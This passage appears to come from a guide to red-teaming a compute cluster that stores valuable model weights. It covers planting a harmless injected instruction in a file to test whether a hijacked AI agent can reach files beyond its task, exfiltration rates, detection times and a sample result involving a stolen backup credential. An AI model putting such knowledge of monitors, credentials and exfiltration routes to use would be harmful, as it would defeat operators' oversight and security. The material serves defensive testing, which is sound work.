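AEGIS also reacts only after a violation has begun. The test attacks sent about 500 bytes at most before detection, but an agent sending 100 MB per second could send 50 MB in half a second. That is enough to leak a file of passwords, though far too little for a checkpoint. The half second also excludes the time the scheduler takes to stop the job, which an operator would have to measure.

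An operator can also test a hijacked agent as a variant of the ordinary job. The testers put a harmless instruction in a file that the agent will read, telling it to open a marked file that its task doesn't require. The cluster passes if the storage servers refuse the request because the job's credential doesn't cover that file. If a monitor stops the agent instead, the testers record a catch and the time it took. The best agent to test is one run by a researcher who belongs to several projects, because it may inherit access to all of them. Giving people a separate account for each project, as Isambard does, would reduce that risk.

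### Testing next to a live training run

A careless test could ruin weeks of training, so the safest approach is to start on idle nodes with the same software and network settings as the training nodes, then repeat a few trials while real jobs are running, because the access rules may change when jobs start.

The defenders' reaction can do more damage than the testers do. If the defenders cut off one of project A's nodes, the other 63 will probably stall. If the job saves a checkpoint every three hours and stops just before the next one, its 512 GPUs would have to repeat three hours of work, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Starting from a test job under project B avoids most of this risk, and any trial that involves project A's nodes should run just after a checkpoint.

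On the fabric, the testers should only try to connect to a small test program that project A runs for them. They should never write to another job's memory, because a stray write could corrupt the model without stopping the job, and it might be days before anyone notices.

Someone also has to be able to stop the test. *Zero Trust Cybersecurity Assessment*, a US Air Force leaflet from the 346th Cyberspace Test and Evaluation Squadron, would place this person on the white team, a neutral group that manages the evaluation and sets its rules. On a cluster, the white team would know every test account and the training schedule. The squadron prefers at least 120 days' notice to plan a test, so an operator should expect to start planning months ahead.

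The security staff on duty should not know the date of the test, because if they do, the measured time to detect will be unrealistically short. Staff did not know the date in CISA's SILENTSHIELD test either.

Testers who use AI agents have to be especially careful about scope. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but neither the company nor its contractor knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Anthropic writes that checking every internet route beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped. The white team should do both, and give the agents a list of the systems they may attack.

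At the end, the operator cancels all the test accounts. This is a good time to measure how long revocation takes, since no real user will lose access.

### Retesting and what to publish

A new driver, switch, storage server or scheduler setting can remove a working check, so the operator should repeat the affected trials after each such change and after every repair. Repeating a failed trial after a repair shows only that one route is closed, so the testers should also try similar routes. They can't combine clean trials from before and after a change. If 10 trials were clean before a driver update and 20 after it, only the 20 count for the present cluster, which gives an upper bound of about 14 percent.

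It helps to record which security controls each trial tests, so the operator knows which trials to repeat when a control changes. The NIST overlay by Guo and colleagues is a convenient list to use. It builds on NIST's moderate set of controls, so an operator with very valuable models should treat it as a minimum.

Some of the retesting can be automated. OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. It is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program has a reason to touch, and developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments.

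CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* is a useful model for publishing the results. CISA describes what its red team did, how the defenders responded and what others can learn, in coordination with an organization it doesn't name. A company that sells computing can't stay anonymous if it wants credit for the result, but it can leave out network addresses, attack methods and unfixed flaws. It can still publish the starting positions, goals, number of trials, first-day failures, times and exclusions.

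For the example cluster, the published result might read: "In November 2026, an outside team chose 30 GPU nodes at random and, with root access on each, tried to read another project's test checkpoint. The storage servers refused all 30 attempts. The team then read the checkpoint with a backup program's credential. Our staff noticed after 9 minutes, and the credential stopped working everywhere 6 minutes later. We have since restricted the backup program's account, and the team's second attempt failed. Outgoing traffic from the whole cluster cannot exceed 100 MB per second. The team did not test the management network."

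A customer can work out from this that a real thief with the backup credential could have taken up to 90 GB, and knows to ask for a test of the management network before putting a valuable model on the cluster.
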